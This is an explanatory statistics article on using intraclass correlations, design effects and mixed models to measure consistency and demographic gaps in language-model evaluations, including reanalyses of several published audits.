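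Suppose the company wants the chatbot's average score over all the tasks that users might send. A high ICC then means that running the same prompt again adds little new information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found ICCs between 0.50 and 0.93 when language models judged the same items ten times. Ten judgements of an item gave only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones.

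The label "good reliability" would be especially misleading for that study's ICCs. They were calculated among items with the same correct answer, so the variation came from how often the models got each item wrong. A high ICC meant a model kept making the same mistake on the same item.

### The usual cut-offs

Many papers label an ICC with a word such as "good" or "poor". The most common scale comes from a 2016 guideline by Terry Koo and Mae Li, in which values below 0.50 are poor, 0.50 to 0.75 moderate, 0.75 to 0.90 good and above 0.90 excellent. *Improving the reliability of measurements in orthopaedics and sports medicine* describes another scale, from Cicchetti and Sparrow, in which "fair" starts at 0.40, "good" at 0.60 and "excellent" at 0.75. An ICC of 0.80 is therefore good on the first scale and excellent on the second. The same article notes that there is no standard acceptable ICC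 value, and that Koo and Li's scale assumes at least three raters and 30 varied targets, so an audit with 20 prompts has too few targets.

The next table shows what Koo and Li's boundaries mean for the company's two aims. The third column assumes that prompt averages and runs follow bell curves.

| ICC | Label that starts here | Chance that one run each puts two random prompts in the wrong order | Number of independent runs that ten runs of one prompt are worth |
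|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | moderate | 25% | 1.8 |
| 0.75 | good | 17% | 1.3 |
| 0.90 | excellent | 10% | 1.1 |

Prompts are easier to tell apart when the ICC earns a better label. But the chance of putting two prompts in the wrong order falls smoothly as the ICC rises, with no sudden change at 0.75. Whether one mistake in six is acceptable depends on how the company will use the ranking. If it only wants a shortlist of weak tasks to examine by hand, even an ICC of 0.50 may be enough.

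The ICC labels don't help with estimating an average. Ten runs of a prompt give barely more information than one run when the ICC is "excellent", and nearly as much as single runs of two prompts when it is "moderate". The cut-offs are also irrelevant to a gap between demographic groups, which depends on a variance that the ICC almost entirely leaves out.

A fixed cut-off is also weak because the choice of prompts can push a model over it. Zhu criticises a study that treated reliability below 0.7 as a sign that a language model could not serve as a judge. The same model could have passed if the samples it scored had differed more in quality.

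### When accuracy changes as well

Mustahsan and colleagues apply Koo and Li's cut-offs to AI agents and treat a rising ICC as a sign of greater consistency. They tested GPT-4o and GPT-5, both with web search, on GAIA, a benchmark of questions that require reasoning and tool use. Each model answered every question 64 times. The ICCs ranged from 0.304 to 0.774, and GPT-5 had the higher ICC at all three difficulty levels. Mustahsan and colleagues conclude that GPT-5 was more reliable as well as more capable.

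The published figures are enough to check this. Multiplying the between-question variance by (1 − ICC) / ICC gives the variance between runs of the same question. For answers scored 0 or 1, the chance that two runs of a question disagree is twice that variance.

| GAIA level | Model | Accuracy | ICC | Within-question variance | Chance that two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | GPT-4o | 22.7% | 0.561 | 0.078 | 16% |
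| 1 | GPT-5 | 62.3% | 0.774 | 0.054 | 11% |
| 2 | GPT-4o | 23.2% | 0.662 | 0.061 | 12% |
| 2 | GPT-5 | 54.2% | 0.745 | 0.064 | 13% |
| 3 (hardest) | GPT-4o | 6.6% | 0.304 | 0.044 | 9% |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 44.2% | 0.629 | 0.094 | 19% |

GPT-5 was more consistent than GPT-4o at Level 1, and there was almost no difference at Level 2. At Level 3, GPT-5's ICC was twice GPT-4o's, but two of its runs were also twice as likely to disagree. GPT-4o was consistent at Level 3 because it failed nearly every question nearly every time. Its ICC was low because its results also varied little between questions.

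Relative to chance, GPT-5 was still more consistent at Level 3. If all the questions had been equally hard for each model, two runs on the same question would have disagreed 12% of the time at GPT-4o's accuracy and 49% of the time at GPT-5's. The actual rates were 9% and 19%, or about 70% and 38% of those figures. So GPT-5's successes depended more on the question and less on luck, as Mustahsan and colleagues say. But a developer who wants to know how often the same request will produce a different outcome needs the 19% figure.

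They also take the rising ICC as evidence that the gain in accuracy was real and not due to a lucky sample. The accuracies are better evidence, because their 95% intervals at Level 3 do not overlap (1% to 12% for GPT-4o and 28% to 60% for GPT-5).

When two models have the same accuracy on the same questions, a higher ICC means more consistent answers. Equal accuracy fixes the total variance, so a higher ICC can come only from less variation between runs. In an example from Mustahsan and colleagues, two agents are both right 73% of the time, with ICCs of 0.66 and 0.30. Two runs of the same question would disagree 13% of the time for the first agent and 28% for the second.

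Comparing ICCs can also correctly identify the less consistent system when accuracies differ. On FRAMES, a set of questions that require information from several documents, GPT-5 with search was more accurate than GPT-4o with search but had a lower ICC (0.50 against 0.74), and its runs did disagree more often (18% of the time against 13%). Mustahsan and colleagues recommend reporting the within-question variance alongside the ICC. This variance shows which system is more consistent, whether or not the ICCs rank them correctly.

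### Ten prompts for one creativity task

The choice of denominator can change an ICC as much as the data can. In *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models to think of uses for a plastic bottle. They worded the request ten ways and ran each wording 100 times per model, for a total of 12,000 responses. An automated system scored the ideas' originality from 1 to 5, and the researchers counted the ideas in each response.

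| Source of variance | Originality | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Differences between language models | 40.94% | 51.25% |
| Differences between prompts | 36.43% | 4.22% |
| Prompts working better with some models than others | 12.07% | 10.83% |
| Differences between runs | 10.56% | 33.70% |

Haase and colleagues report every figure except the 10.83%, which is what remains after subtracting the others from 100%.

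Prompts account for 36% of the variance in originality across all 12 models. But an auditor who tests one chatbot needs the share within a given model. Differences between models cannot contribute to that, so 40.94% drops out of the denominator and leaves 59.06%. The 12.07% moves into the numerator, because a prompt that works unusually well with one model is, for anyone using only that model, just a better prompt. The prompt share of originality within a model is therefore

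(36.43 + 12.07) / 59.06 = 0.82

The same calculation for the number of ideas gives (4.22 + 10.83) / 48.75 = 0.31, or 31%, compared with 4% across all models. Both the 36% and the 82% are correct, but only the 82% is comparable with the ICC of 0.90 in the 20-prompt audit. The 82% is an average over the 12 models, and a single model could be well above or below it. Grok 4.1, for example, ranked first for originality with one prompt and as low as eleventh with others.

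The same responses gave very different ICCs for originality and the number of ideas, which also shows that an ICC applies only to the score it was calculated for. Several of the prompts asked for unusual ideas and none asked for more ideas, so it is not surprising that they affected originality much more than the number of ideas.

Haase and colleagues give a 95% interval of 35.8% to 37.1% for the prompt share of originality. The interval is narrow because they resampled only the runs and kept the same ten prompts each time. If the ten prompts are treated as a sample from a wider population of prompts, the uncertainty is far greater. With nine degrees of freedom and normally distributed prompt effects, the between-prompt variance could be anywhere from about half to more than three times the estimate.

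But it isn't obvious what that population would be. Five of the prompts added something substantial, such as an example, a list of fields to draw on or the statement that the model was the most creative person on the planet. Four others made minor changes, such as paraphrasing the basic request, reordering it or adding spelling mistakes, and these made no significant difference to originality. Most of the 82% therefore seems to come from asking for originality more effectively, and a study limited to paraphrases would probably have found a much smaller share.

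### Dependence on the task and dependence on the wording

Each of the 20 tasks in the audit has only one wording, so the auditor cannot tell how much of the between-prompt variance of 0.90 comes from differences between tasks and how much comes from the choice of wording.

Suppose differences between tasks account for 0.80 of the variance in scores, and differences between wordings of the same task account for 0.10. If a user rewords a task, the two responses will tend to get similar scores, with a correlation of 0.80. If the two variances are swapped, the correlation will be only 0.10, but the audit would report an ICC of 0.90 in both cases. A high ICC over different tasks is therefore not evidence either way about whether the chatbot is sensitive to wording.

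Separating the two requires several wordings of each task. *Brittlebench* (2026) uses this design and divides the variance in a model's scores among item difficulty, changes to the item's wording and differences between runs.

*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) shows how much the wording of a question can affect whether a model answers it correctly. Four language models answered about 400 questions from three benchmarks, with seven equivalent wordings of each question and five runs of each wording. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, two answers to the same question differed in correctness more often when the wordings were different than when they were the same. The exception was a model that got only about 1% of the questions right, so its answers rarely differed in correctness.

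When Qwen-3 8B answered TruthfulQA questions, its answers disagreed 6.6% of the time across repeated runs of the same wording and 17.2% of the time across different wordings. Halving these figures gives variances of 0.033 for runs alone and 0.086 for wording and runs together. Wording therefore contributed about 0.053, more than the runs did. If the researchers had used one wording per question, that 0.053 would have counted as variance between questions and raised the ICC.

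Kishore's tutorial illustrates the same point with its simulated ratings, where the clusters are the texts and the prompts are wordings of the scoring instruction. Repeated runs with one model and one wording agreed almost perfectly, with a typical coefficient of 0.93. When Kishore also counted differences between models and between wordings as error, the reliability of a single rating fell to 0.74. If the model is fixed and only the wording varies, the same variances give 0.84. Lowering the temperature would have raised the 0.93 further, but it would not have reduced disagreements between wordings.

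Real judges can be sensitive in the same way. Yagubyan reworded the instruction to the two judges without changing its meaning and tried both versions on ten questions. The majority verdict changed in 5 of the 20 cases. Some of these changes may be due to chance, since several verdicts were already close. Still, more runs with the original instruction could not have revealed this sensitivity to wording. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* similarly distinguishes noise that shrinks with averaging from sensitivity to choices such as the prompt.

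An auditor who wants to know about wording could write three versions of each of the 20 tasks and replace the single random intercept with two:

`score ~ x + (1 | task) + (1 | task:wording)`

The first intercept estimates the variance between tasks, and the second estimates the variance between wordings of the same task. Three versions per task give 40 degrees of freedom for the wording variance, compared with 19 for the variance between tasks.

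## When between-prompt variance affects a comparison of demographic groups

In the 20-prompt audit, the between-prompt variance (0.90) is far larger than the variance between runs (0.10) or the variance across prompts in the gap between women and men (0.04). In a nested audit, the between-prompt variance causes almost all of the uncertainty in the estimated gap, but in a crossed audit it has no effect on that estimate.

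### The standard error in a crossed audit

Take P prompts, each with R runs for women and R runs for men. For each prompt, the auditor averages the women's scores and the men's scores, then subtracts:

women's average = mean + gap/2 + u + v/2 + average of R values of e

men's average = mean − gap/2 + u − v/2 + average of R other values of e

difference = gap + v + difference between the two averages of e

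The prompt's u appears in both averages, so it cancels. An easy prompt raises women's and men's scores by the same amount and leaves the difference between them unchanged.

The remaining v has variance σ²v, and each average of R runs has variance σ²e/R. The auditor then averages the differences over P independent prompts, which divides their variance by P:

variance of the estimated gap (crossed) = (σ²v + 2σ²e/R) / P

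In the example, the variance of the estimate is (0.04 + 0.02) / 20 = 0.003. Its square root, 0.055, is the standard error. This is the standard deviation the estimate would have if the auditor repeated the study many times with new prompts and new runs.

*Statistical Power and Optimal Design for Multisite Randomized Trials* (Raudenbush and Liu, 2000) derives the same formula for medical and educational trials that compare two treatments at each of many sites. The sites in these trials correspond to prompts, and the participants correspond to runs.

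The auditor needs no special software when every prompt has the same number of runs. The auditor calculates the gap for each of the 20 prompts, then divides the standard deviation of those gaps by √20 to get the standard error. In the example, the observed gaps have an expected standard deviation of about 0.245, which again gives a standard error of 0.055. *handmade clubSandwich* derives this rule for balanced trials, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of sites minus one. Prompts correspond to sites here, so the auditor has 19 degrees of freedom.

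Comparing scores on the same prompts makes much smaller differences detectable in practice. Wang gives the example of two language models with about 50% accuracy on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. If the analysis ignores that both models answered the same problems, their accuracies must differ by 11 percentage points to be significant at the 5% level. Comparing the models problem by problem, and averaging over many answers to each problem, lowers this to 2 to 4 points. The same calculation applies when the two sets of scores come from one model and two demographic groups.

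### The standard error in a nested audit

In a nested audit, half of the P prompts have women's names and the other half have men's. Nothing cancels u, because no prompt has scores for both groups. The average score of one prompt has variance σ²u + σ²v/4 + σ²e/R. Averaging over P/2 prompts divides this by P/2, and subtracting one group's average from the other's doubles it:

variance of the estimated gap (nested) = 4(σ²u + σ²v/4 + σ²e/R) / P

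Suppose the auditor gives ten of the 20 prompts women's names and the other ten men's names, and runs each prompt 20 times to keep the total at 400 responses. The estimated gap then has a variance of 4 × (0.90 + 0.01 + 0.005) / 20 = 0.183 and a standard error of 0.43, more than five times the average gap of 0.08. Using 40 prompts with ten runs each would reduce the standard error only to 0.30.

The following table changes the between-prompt variance and keeps everything else in the two 20-prompt designs the same.

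| Between-prompt variance | ICC | Standard error, crossed | Standard error, nested |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.055 | 0.15 |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.055 | 0.43 |
| 9.00 | 0.99 | 0.055 | 1.34 |

A high ICC is therefore a strong reason to doubt the precision of the measured gap in a nested comparison, but no reason to doubt it in a crossed one.

Hedges (2025) explains in *Practical Aspects of Design for Group Randomized Trials* that when a trial assigns whole schools to treatments, differences between schools average out only over the number of schools, however many pupils each school has. Researchers still use such trials when treatments could spread within a school, for example when teachers share new materials with colleagues. An auditor rarely has this reason to nest prompts within demographic groups, because a language model carries nothing over from one run to the next if each run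 starts a new conversation and any memory feature is off.

Some prompts make sense for only one group, such as a question about the user's own pregnancy, so the comparison has to be nested. The auditor can then reduce the between-prompt variance by adding facts about the prompts to the statistical model. In the earlier example, task type explained 0.64 of the between-prompt variance of 0.90. If both groups have equally many prompts of each type, adjusting for type lowers the nested standard error from 0.43 to 0.23. Hedges likewise finds that information about clusters helps much more than information about individuals within them.

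### Two ways to get the standard error wrong

The same 400 scores can produce very different standard errors, depending on how the auditor analyses them.

| Analysis | Crossed, 20 prompts | Nested, 20 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct standard error | 0.055 | 0.43 |
| All 400 responses treated as independent | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Random intercept for prompts, no random slope | 0.033 | 0.43 |

An auditor who treats the responses as independent divides the whole variance of the scores, 1.01, by 200 for each group. The variance of the estimated gap is then 1.01 × (1/200 + 1/200) = 0.0101, which gives a standard error of 0.10. This is too large for the crossed audit, where most of the 1.01 cancels. The auditor would count a gap as significant only if the estimate reached 0.20, and would miss many real gaps. The same standard error is far too small for the nested audit. If women and men did equally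 well on average, about 65% of such audits would still produce a significant gap.

A random intercept corrects the nested analysis. In the crossed audit it removes the between-prompt variance, but the model still holds the gap constant across prompts. The variation in the gap therefore goes into the residual, whose variance becomes 0.11, and the analysis treats the residuals of all 400 responses as independent. This gives the estimated gap a variance of 0.11 × (1/200 + 1/200) = 0.0011 and a standard error of 0.033. But all the runs of a prompt share the same v, so only more prompts can reduce its contribution.

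If the audit produced an estimate of 0.08, the intercept-only model would give a p-value of about 0.02, and the correct analysis would give about 0.16.

This error grows with the number of runs. The next table shows how often an intercept-only model would report a significant gap if the true average gap were zero, with the crossed audit fixed at 20 prompts.

| Runs per prompt with each name | Correct standard error | Standard error without a random slope | False findings at the 5% level |
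|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.110 | 0.110 | 5% |
| 10 | 0.055 | 0.033 | 23% |
| 100 | 0.046 | 0.010 | 65% |

Leaving out the slope does no harm when each prompt is run once per name, because each prompt then contributes only one difference and the residual contains the right mixture of v and e. An auditor who adds runs per name but keeps the intercept-only model makes false findings more likely.

### Random slopes and the case against always including them

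Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013), in *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, measured the problem in simulated language experiments. In one set of simulations, 24 people responded to 12 or 24 items, each of which appeared under both conditions. The conditions did not differ on average, but the difference between them varied across people and items. Models with only random intercepts gave a significant difference in 44% of the experiments with 12 items and 50% of those with 24, although the nominal rate was 5%. Models with all the random slopes the design allowed gave one in about 6%.

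The intercept-only models' apparent advantage in finding real effects disappeared when Barr and colleagues made the significance threshold strict enough to bring false findings down to 5%. With that correction, these models detected a real effect in 53% of the 24-item experiments, compared with 59% for the models with slopes after the same correction.

The rate of false findings depends on how much the effects vary. Barr and colleagues drew the slope variances from the same range as the residual variance, so the two were equal on average, and they left out slopes for both people and items. The 20-prompt audit has only one slope to leave out, and that slope's variance is less than half the residual variance, so the audit's rate of false findings is 23% rather than 50%.

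Intercept-only models were common when Barr and colleagues surveyed a leading journal in the field. Of 20 articles that used mixed models, six stated that they used random intercepts only, and another six did not say which random effects they included.

The same practice appears in research on language models. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) compares how far several models' advice departs from the values of users' countries. To check whether clustering affects the results, it refits the analysis of 837 responses with random intercepts for prompts, for countries, or for combinations of the two. The prompt ICC is 0.27, and the main results stay significant in all three versions. None of the three includes random slopes, which would let the differences between language models vary from prompt to prompt, so their agreement is weak evidence that the results would hold if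 random slopes were added.

Barr and colleagues recommend including every random slope that the design permits when researchers test a hypothesis they set in advance. Matuschek, Kliegl and colleagues (2015) object in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* that this can waste statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. They simulated 50 people responding to 20 items under two conditions, with an effect that did not vary. The fullest model detected the effect 36% of the time, compared with 46% for the intercept-only model. It was also stricter than necessary, producing false findings in 3% of experiments instead of 5%. They suggest starting with the full model and removing terms that the data do not support, using a lenient test so that a slope can stay in without strong evidence.

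A second objection is that full models are often too complicated to estimate. *Parsimonious Mixed Models* (Bates, Kliegl and colleagues, 2015) reanalysed an experiment with 56 people, 32 items and three two-way manipulations. The full model had 72 variances and correlations for people and items, but the data clearly supported only three variances, one of them a random slope for items. The conclusions about average effects were the same with the full and the reduced model.

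Both objections are weak when applied to one slope in a simple crossed audit. Suppose the gap is the same on all 20 prompts. Including the slope leaves the auditor with 19 degrees of freedom instead of 379, so the estimate must exceed 2.09 standard errors instead of 1.97 to be significant. The chance of detecting a true gap of 0.08 falls from about 71% to 67%. That loss is small compared with the 23% false-finding rate that omitting the slope would produce if the gap does vary. With four prompts, the estimate would have to exceed 3.18 standard errors and the loss of power would be much greater, but an audit that small also has little chance of showing that the slope is unnecessary. Barr and colleagues note that in small datasets generally, a test may reject a slope simply because there is too little data to detect it.

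The objections matter more when an audit compares many groups. For the eight patient identities in the study by Young and Matthews, a full set of random effects would have 8 × 9 / 2 = 36 variances and covariances for the clinical cases alone, and few audits have enough prompts to estimate that many. An auditor who wants to test one comparison, such as Black versus white patients, can instead calculate that gap for each case and analyse the resulting list. This accounts for how the gap varies between cases without estimating all 36 values.

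### How much the gap can vary when the ICC is high

A high ICC leaves little variance for anything except prompts, which limits how much the gap between groups can vary from prompt to prompt. This limit is loose, so a high ICC does not make the random slope unnecessary.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, show which variances end up in the residual when a crossed analysis has no random slope. For a balanced audit with many runs of each prompt, the residual contains the run variance plus a quarter of the prompt-by-group variance. The residual's share of the total is 1 − ICC, so:

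σ²e + σ²v/4 = (1 − ICC) × total variance

The run variance cannot be negative. The prompt-by-group variance is therefore largest when runs do not vary at all and the whole residual comes from the gap:

σ²v ≤ 4(1 − ICC) × total variance

Taking the square root gives the largest possible standard deviation of the gap across prompts, in standard deviations of the scores.

| ICC from an intercept-only model | Largest standard deviation of the gap |
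|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.90 | 0.63 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 |
| 0.99 | 0.20 |

These limits are high compared with the gaps that audits usually look for. Raudenbush and Liu follow the psychologist Jacob Cohen in calling a difference of 0.20 standard deviations "small", and the average gap in the 20-prompt audit is only 0.08. If the ICC were 0.95 and the gap varied as much as the limit allows, the gaps on 95% of prompts would range from about 0.8 in favour of men to 1.0 in favour of women. Men would do better on 43% of prompts, even though women did better by 0.08 on average.

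The actual variation in the gap is usually well below the limit, because differences between runs account for some of the residual. In the example, the residual is 0.11, so the limit on σ²v is 0.44, eleven times the true value. With repeated runs, we can estimate that differences between runs make up 0.10 of the residual. Multiplying the remaining 0.01 by four recovers the true value of 0.04. This subtraction is impossible with only one run per prompt and name, but the limit is then tighter, at 2(1 − ICC) × total variance, because half of σ²v goes into the residual rather than a quarter.

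The limit also holds only if the ICC comes from data in which each prompt appears with both groups. Many testers calculate it from repeated runs of identical inputs, and that ICC places no limit on the gap. A model that always gives the same reply to the same input has an ICC of 1, but changing the name in the input could still change the score by any amount.

In *When the Top Answer Decides*, Havinga (2026) tested six "decision models", which return a probability for each of a fixed set of answers, on 70 yes/no decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan or a visa. Five of the models ran locally and gave identical answers to identical inputs. Four of those five gave women a significantly higher probability of a favourable answer than men.

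### Scores at the floor or ceiling

A mix of very easy and very hard prompts can raise the ICC and hide a gap between groups. If a model solves one prompt nearly every time and fails another nearly every time, its results hardly vary within either prompt but differ almost as much as possible between the two. Women's and men's results also have almost no room to differ on either prompt.

Suppose a woman's name raises the log-odds of success by 0.4 on every prompt, compared with a man's name. The ICC in the following table is on the probability scale.

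| Chance of success on the prompts | ICC | Gap in success rates |
|---|---|---|
| 50% on every prompt | 0.00 | 10.0 percentage points |
| 80% on half of them, 20% on the other half | 0.36 | 6.4 points |
| 99% on half of them, 1% on the other half | 0.96 | 0.4 points |

The name has the same effect on the log-odds in all three rows, but an auditor who compared success rates would almost certainly miss it in the last row. A typical model got the same result every time, pass or fail, on about 80% of Zhou and colleagues' programming problems. In an audit that used a similar set, a gap could easily appear on only about a fifth of the problems.

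If the model succeeds nearly every time on every prompt, the gap is just as hard to see, even though the ICC can be low. An auditor should therefore look at the distribution of prompt averages as well as the ICC.

Prompts with extreme success rates can also make the gap between groups vary on one scale but not on another. Suppose half of the prompts have a 50% chance of success and half have a 99% chance. A constant log-odds gap of 0.4 is then 10 percentage points on the first half and 0.4 points on the second. An analysis of success rates would find a large prompt-by-group variance, while a logistic model would find none. Both results are correct, so a claim that the gap varies between prompts is incomplete unless it includes the scale.

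Whether a hidden gap matters depends on why the scores are extreme. If a chatbot answers easy questions correctly for everyone, women and men get equally good answers to those questions. But a judge may give 10 out of 10 to both a good cover letter and a better one because the scale has no higher mark, so users get letters of different quality with the same score. A scale with more room at the top, or a judge that compares the two letters directly, could reveal the difference.

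A decision rule can hide gaps in a similar way. In the five models that favoured women in Havinga's test, the difference was only 0.05 to 0.10 in log-odds. Replacing a man with a woman changed the top answer in 1% to 3.5% of cases across all six models, because most probabilities were too far from 50% for such a small shift to change the decision. When probabilities are near 50%, a decision rule can instead exaggerate a small, consistent preference. When Havinga asked one model who had written children's phrases with no clue to gender, it gave "girl" an average probability of 59% compared with "boy", but "girl" was its top answer 89% of the times it chose one of the two.

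### When demographic groups write different prompts

A crossed audit tests whether the same request gets a better answer when it seems to come from one kind of person than from another. The audit uses identical wording for every group, so it cannot detect whether a chatbot gives one group worse answers because of how its members tend to write.

Suppose women tend to phrase the requests in the 20-prompt audit in a way that lowers the score by 0.30 points, whatever name appears. The crossed audit would still find a gap of 0.08 in favour of women. If women and men wrote their own requests for the same tasks, the gap would be 0.22 in favour of men. Both figures would be correct, because the first measures the effect of the name alone and the second the combined effect of name and wording.

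Zhong, Teku and Tandon (2025), in *Prompt Fairness*, tried to measure the effect of wording. They turned records from a dataset of adults' jobs, education and incomes into questions about whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year. One language model rewrote each question as if a white woman, a white man, a Black woman or a Black man were asking about somebody else. A second model then answered each version.

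| Supposed writer | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| White woman | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| White man | 0.70 | 0.11 |
| Black woman | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| Black man | 0.75 | 0.09 |

Zhong and colleagues define sensitivity as the uncertainty that remains in the answer once the task, the group and the exact wording are known. This makes it a counterpart of within-prompt variance, calculated separately for each group. A separate measure is the distance between the distributions of answers that two groups receive for the same task. For the income questions, taking a majority vote over several rewordings reduced the largest of these distances from 0.16 to about 0.09.

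Their results suggest that wording can matter, but they are poor evidence about real Black women. No Black women wrote the prompts. The published example of a question in a Black woman's voice opens with "Hey girl" and uses a mock misspelling of "education". It ends with the rewriting model's apology for using stereotypes, which was left in the text sent to the second model. That apology may explain the wrong answer to the question better than anything about how Black women write. All four accuracies are also multiples of 0.05, as they would be in a test with 20 records, and in a test that small the difference between 0.60 and 0.70 would be two answers.

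*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* compares names and wording more carefully. The researchers took thousands of requests for medical, salary and legal advice and signalled race in several ways, including adding a first name to an otherwise unchanged request and translating the request into African American Vernacular English, a dialect that many Black Americans speak. A native speaker reviewed the translations.

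Names produced little or no average difference between Black and white users. Dialect and explicit statements of race often produced one, and the direction of the difference depended on the model and the kind of advice. An audit based on names alone would have missed these differences. The dialect requests were translations, so they show how the models respond to features of the dialect. They do not show how much those features affect Black users as a whole, since many Black users do not write that way.

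An auditor can choose among three comparisons, each of which tests a different kind of fairness.

| What the auditor compares | Fairness question | Variances that make the gap uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| The same prompt with different names | Does the same request get an equally good answer whoever seems to be asking? | the gap's variation and runs |
| The same task in each group's own words | Do people who want the same thing get equally good help when they ask in their own way? | the gap's variation, wording and runs |
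| Each group's own real requests | Do the groups get equally good help with whatever they ask? | all of these, plus differences between tasks |

In the second comparison, task difficulty cancels out of the gap between groups, but differences in wording still add variance. If each group has its own wording of each of T tasks, and σ²w is the variance between wordings of one task, the variance of the estimated gap is (σ²v + 2σ²w + 2σ²e/R) / T. In the earlier example, the between-prompt variance of 0.90 was split into either 0.80 for tasks and 0.10 for wordings, or 0.10 for tasks and 0.80 for wordings. With 20 tasks, the standard error is 0.11 when the wording variance is 0.10 and 0.29 when it is 0.80, although the ICC is the same in both cases.

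An auditor who finds a gap in the second comparison can look for its cause by sending every wording twice, once with a woman's name and once with a man's. If wordings written by women score lower under both names, the model is responding less well to the wording. If the score depends on the name and not on who wrote the request, the model is treating users differently by apparent gender. A gap could also appear only when the name matches the gender of the person who wrote the request.

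The third comparison is nested because women and men sent different requests, so all of the between-prompt variance adds to the uncertainty in the gap. Adjusting for the type of task makes the estimate more precise, but it can change what the gap means. If women ask more legal questions than men do, and the chatbot answers legal questions badly for everyone, women get worse help on average. Adjusting for task type removes that disadvantage from the measured gap.

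## How many prompts and how many runs to use

Rerunning a prompt takes almost no effort, so testers often enlarge a study by adding runs instead of prompts. But runs of the same prompt resemble each other, so ten of them contain less information than one run each of ten different prompts. For estimating an average score, the ICC determines how much less. For estimating a gap between demographic groups, the effect of repeating prompts depends on which clusters the groups share.

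### The design effect and the effective sample size

Suppose a tester averages R runs of a prompt. Each run has a total variance of σ², and any two runs have a correlation equal to the ICC. The variance of their sum is R variances of σ² plus R(R − 1) covariances of ICC × σ². Dividing by R² gives the variance of the average:

variance of the average = (σ²/R) × (1 + (R − 1) × ICC)

If the responses were independent, the variance of their mean would be σ²/R. The other factor, 1 + (R − 1) × ICC, is the design effect, which Leslie Kish introduced in 1965 for surveys that sample people in clusters. Confidence intervals widen by the square root of the design effect. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a design effect of 1.5 makes an interval about 22.5% wider.

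Dividing the number of runs by the design effect gives the effective sample size:

effective sample size = R / (1 + (R − 1) × ICC)

With 250 runs and an ICC of 0.69, the design effect is 1 + 249 × 0.69 = 172.8, and the effective sample size is 250 / 172.8 = 1.45. The first ten runs are equivalent to 1.39 independent ones, so the other 240 add only 0.06. More runs can't raise the effective sample size above 1/ICC, which also rounds to 1.45.

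*Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* covers seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Ten judgements of an item were worth 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones, and larger models were not noticeably more or less repetitive than smaller ones. For the least repetitive model and the benchmark's standard judging prompt, going from ten judgements to twenty would raise the effective number of independent judgements from 1.81 to 1.89, and more judgements could never raise it above 1.99. For the most repetitive model, going from ten to twenty would raise it from 1.116 to 1.123.

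The same study simulated how this affects majority voting. When ten judgements of each item were independent, their majority was right 99.6% of the time, compared with 86.3% for a single judgement. At an ICC of 0.90, the majority and a single judgement were both right 86.5% of the time, because voting removes random mistakes but not those the model makes nearly every time.

### An audit with 225,000 decisions

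Gallo, Baiocchi and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing best practices in large language model research*, reanalysed an audit that had treated repeated runs as independent. In that audit, von Wedel and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to accept or reject 30 medical abstracts. Each abstract appeared under 30 university affiliations, ten from each of three tiers of prestige, and GPT-3.5 judged every combination 250 times, for a total of 225,000 decisions.

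GPT-3.5 accepted 38.4% of the submissions from top-tier universities, 37.5% from the middle tier and 36.7% from the low tier. The following table shows the odds ratios for acceptance, with 95% intervals. A ratio above 1 means that the tier had higher odds of acceptance than the middle tier.

| Comparison | All decisions treated as independent | Random intercepts for abstract and university |
|---|---|---|
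| Top tier and middle tier | 1.04 (1.02 to 1.06), p < 0.001 | 1.07 (0.95 to 1.22), p = 0.27 |
| Low tier and middle tier | 0.97 (0.95 to 0.99), p = 0.002 | 0.94 (0.83 to 1.07), p = 0.36 |

Both differences stopped being significant once the model included the clusters. Gallo and colleagues found an ICC of 0.69 and calculated that the 250 runs of each combination were worth 1.45 independent ones. They estimated that the power to detect a difference of 5 percentage points fell from 100% to 33%. They concluded that there was no evidence of bias and that the original study should have used more abstracts.

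### Abstracts shared between tiers, universities not

Gallo and colleagues were right that the original intervals were too narrow, but the ICC of 0.69 is not the reason. Vierron and Giraudeau (2009), in *Design effect in multicenter studies*, derive a design effect for comparing two groups of patients across several hospitals:

design effect = 1 + (S − 1) × ICC

S measures how unevenly the groups are spread across the clusters. If every hospital has the same mix of the two groups, S is 0 and the design effect is 1 − ICC. Clustering then makes the comparison more precise, as in a crossed audit. If each hospital treats only one group, S is roughly the number of patients per hospital, and the formula becomes the one for repeated runs.

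Differences between abstracts cancel when tiers are compared, because every abstract appeared in all three, but differences between universities remain because each university belonged to only one tier. If the published 0.69 is a latent-scale ICC, as is usual for a logistic model, the variance between abstracts is about 7.3 on the log-odds scale. The published interval from 0.95 to 1.22 implies a standard error of 0.064. With ten universities per tier, a variance between universities of only about 0.02 would be enough to produce that standard error.

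Universities therefore account for about 0.2% of the latent variance but nearly all the width of the interval. All 7,500 decisions for a university share whatever advantage its name gives, and only ten universities represent each tier. Using 40 universities per tier would roughly halve the interval, while 120 abstracts would barely change it. However, the model assumes that prestige has the same effect on every abstract. If the effect varies, the interval is still too narrow, and more abstracts would also help.

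The estimate of 33% power is much too low. It comes from a formula for trials that assign whole clusters to a single treatment, and it treats the 300 combinations of abstract and university in each tier as separate clusters. These would be equivalent to 300 × 1.45 = 435 independent decisions per tier, which gives 33% power. But the standard error in the corrected analysis corresponds to about 0.8 percentage points. A 5-point difference would be about six times that, so the study would almost certainly have detected it.

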